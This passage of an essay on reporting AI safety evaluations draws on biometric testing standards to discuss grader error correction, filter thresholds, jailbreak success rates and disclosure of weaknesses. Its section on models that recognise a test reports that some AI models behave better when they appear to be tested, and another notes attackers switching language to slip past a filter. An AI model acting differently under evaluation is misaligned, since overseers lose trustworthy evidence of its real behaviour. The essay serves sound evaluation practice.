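This gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ 0.88, or 1%. To estimate the grader's error rates, the tester needs a sample of answers that people have also graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in both the test and this sample.

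The correction can fail when a tester uses it to compare models. Fiedler had two AI graders mark two models' answers to biology questions, and both graders judged one model's answers much less accurately than the other's. Applying the same correction to both models could make the worse model appear better, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the grader's quality separately for each model.

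These questions had an answer key. A statistical correction can remove a grader's errors only if people agree on what counts as an error. If two companies have different policies on advice about illegal drugs, for example, their rates measure different things, and a statistical correction can't make them comparable.

### Decisions that need one number

A company has to decide whether to release a model and where to set a filter's threshold, so someone has to turn all the figures into a single answer. The pairs of error rates help with this, because they show what the company gives up at each setting:

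| Threshold | Harmful prompts missed per day | Harmless prompts flagged per day | Percent correct in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43 | 500,000 | 95.1% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 111,000 | 98.0% |
| 0.8 | 205 | 10,000 | 97.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 105 more harmful prompts a day and wrongly flags about 101,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 960 for each extra harmful prompt caught. Lowering it again to 0.3 wrongly flags about 6,800 more harmless prompts for each extra harmful one caught. If the company thinks missing a harmful prompt is 3,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, it should choose 0.5. A company worried about help with biological weapons might put the ratio at 100,000 and choose 0.3.

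Percent correct is also higher at 0.5 in the test, but only because a tenth of the test prompts were harmful. With the real mix of prompts, it is higher at 0.8.

An AI developer could also publish, next to the error rates, an overall figure that weights errors by how serious their consequences are, as ISO/IEC permits. For release decisions, STREAM asks developers to state which results would show that a model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability. This gives developers a clear rule for the decision without reducing the test to one score.

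### Models that recognise a test

The experiments described earlier suggest that some AI models behave differently when they appear to recognise a test, which a photograph in a face recognition test can't do. This objection to reporting results the same way is serious for a model that acts as an agent over many steps, but it matters little for a simple filter that scores one prompt at a time.

Misleading test results also occur outside AI. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests for its diesel cars. Volkswagen was responsible for that deception, whereas an AI model could behave better in tests without its developer intending or knowing it.

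Developers can treat whether the model recognises the test as another condition to record. They can count how often the model mentions that it might be in a test and report its behaviour in those runs separately. They can also build tests from real requests and compare the results with monitoring data collected after release. Reuel and colleagues include "contamination, gaming & awareness" among the topics an evaluation report should cover.

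None of this fully solves the problem, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. The runs in which it doesn't raise the possibility may therefore not be a fair sample of its behaviour in real use. Biometric testing has no remedy for this. The problem also affects a single accuracy figure as much as a pair of error rates, so it justifies trusting all test results less, but not reporting fewer of them.

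### Deliberate attacks

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers some of the deliberate attacks that 19795-1 excludes: those made in front of the camera or sensor, such as wearing a mask. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) explains in its introduction why these attacks need a different kind of test.

An ordinary test can use a group of people who represent the intended users, and a second such group should give similar error rates. Nobody can collect a representative sample of attacks, because there may be tens of thousands of possible variations, a skilled attacker will do better than an unskilled one, and attackers look for whatever works. According to ISO/IEC, testers can't assume that error rates from one set of attacks apply to another, and a second laboratory may not be able to reproduce those rates.

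The standard therefore has testers rate each type of attack separately. The Czech edition, Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh's *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), includes the English text of the rules on metrics. The two main error rates for an attack detector are the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER):

APCER for one type of attack = attacks of that type accepted as genuine ÷ all attacks of that type

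BPCER = genuine attempts classified as attacks ÷ all genuine attempts

A report that combines APCER and BPCER, for example by averaging them, does not conform. This rule is stricter than 19795-1, which only advises against such averages. A tester who wants a single figure can report the BPCER at a fixed APCER, such as 5%.

To summarise several types of attack, the standard recommends the highest APCER instead of the average. ISO/IEC illustrates the reason with two systems, each tested on ten types of attack:

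| | Attacks detected overall | Detected, types 1 to 9 | Detected, type 10 | Highest APCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| System 2 | 85% | 85% | 85% | 15% |

System 1 has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth type can get in every time. System 1 is still the better choice in some circumstances, such as when a guard at the door would notice the tenth type.

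An average is also easy to improve without improving the system. Suppose a company tests its AI filter against five types of jailbreak, with the same number of attempts for each. Four types never work and one works half the time, so the average success rate is 10%. If the company adds five more types that never work to the test, the average falls to 5%. The highest rate is still 50%, which is what matters to an attacker who knows which type to use.

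Testing more types of attack can raise the highest rate but never lower it, so a thorough tester may report a worse figure than a less thorough one. The standard addresses this by limiting the calculation to attacks up to a stated "attack potential", a measure of the attacker's knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. AI testers could similarly report the hours they spent, the number of attempts they made, and their level of expertise and access.

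The attack potential ratings used for biometric systems may transfer imperfectly to AI. They distinguish the effort of finding an attack from the effort of using it. For a text jailbreak, the effort of using it can be close to zero, because anyone can copy a prompt that an expert spent weeks developing. A report that gives only the effort of finding the jailbreak could make the model seem safer than it is.

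A system can also resist attacks by rejecting nearly everyone. For complete verification systems, the standard therefore requires the sum of the rate at which impostors' attacks succeed and the false reject rate (FRR):

| Setting | Successful attacks | FRR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 0% | 65% | 65% |
| Lenient | 41% | 1% | 42% |
| Optimised (separate example) | 3% | 4% | 7% |

A jailbreak result likewise needs a refusal rate for harmless requests beside it. The sum is less convincing because it gives both errors equal weight, as the half total error rate does. This seems inconsistent with the rule against combining error rates for attack detectors. Testers must still report both parts, so a reader can weight them differently.

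AI developers often use attack success rates to claim that one model is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many of these comparisons are unsound. Two rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing, so each test must define success, the set of harmful goals and what the attacker can do. One test might count an attack as successful if any of many attempts works, while another allows a single attempt. Comparing their rates is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

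The tests must also measure something relevant to safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of defining an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A grader could apply this rule perfectly, but the results would still not measure safety.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 warns that attack test results give no information about how well a system detects attacks that were not tested. In security evaluations under the Common Criteria, an international framework for assessing computer products, a product fails if there is one repeatable attack within the chosen attack potential, however good the product's error rates are.

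### Publishing results that attackers can read

If the company publishes its results by language, attackers may switch to the second language. If all 1,000 daily harmful prompts were in that language, the filter would miss about 460 instead of 100. This objection to publishing is stronger for language than for lighting at a border gate, because attackers can change language with only a translation tool.

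Keeping the weakness secret offers limited protection, because attackers can find it by trying a few languages. Customers are less likely to look for it. The company also has more reason to fix a weakness that others know about.

A company can publish the size of a weakness without revealing where it is. It could state that the filter misses 46% of harmful prompts in the worst language it tested, and name the language only to customers who need to know. ISO/IEC 30107-3 allows public versions of a report to remove or generalise sensitive details. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving such details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that body in the public report. Without that statement, a company could use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result.

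### What AI testers can adopt

A company that has tested both harmful and harmless prompts can report both error rates without further testing. The invented company had both rates before it calculated its 98%. It also knew the threshold, the languages and the number of prompts, and could work out the margins of error in a few minutes. AI safety evaluations can easily adopt these parts of biometric practice, and a company has little excuse for leaving them out.

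Reporting by threshold needs some adaptation for a model that doesn't produce a score. Its developer can instead state the system prompt, reasoning effort and number of attempts, and report both error rates for each combination tested. This would give a few separate points instead of a DET curve, and settings between those points may not give error rates between the measured ones.

Jailbreak success rates are less stable than biometric error rates, because they can change overnight when someone publishes a new technique. Developers should date their attack results and repeat the tests, and readers should treat an old result as evidence only about the attacks used in that test.

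Biometric testing also benefits from having NIST run every algorithm on the same images, and AI evaluation has few equivalents. Reuel and colleagues examined more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that, for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported results. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the wording of the prompt. A better reporting format would help readers find these gaps, but someone else would still have to rerun the test to check the result.

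In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues doubted that model cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading results. They wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators, and they wanted outside audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards.

Even in biometrics, not everyone follows the standard. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) finds that research papers on faces, voices, irises and fingerprints still tend to use different measures, including accuracy and equal error rates, despite ISO/IEC's guidance. Its experiments also show that the full AUC and the error rates at a useful threshold can rank two face-recognition systems in opposite orders. A voluntary standard for AI safety results would probably have the same problem unless regulators or large customers insisted on it.
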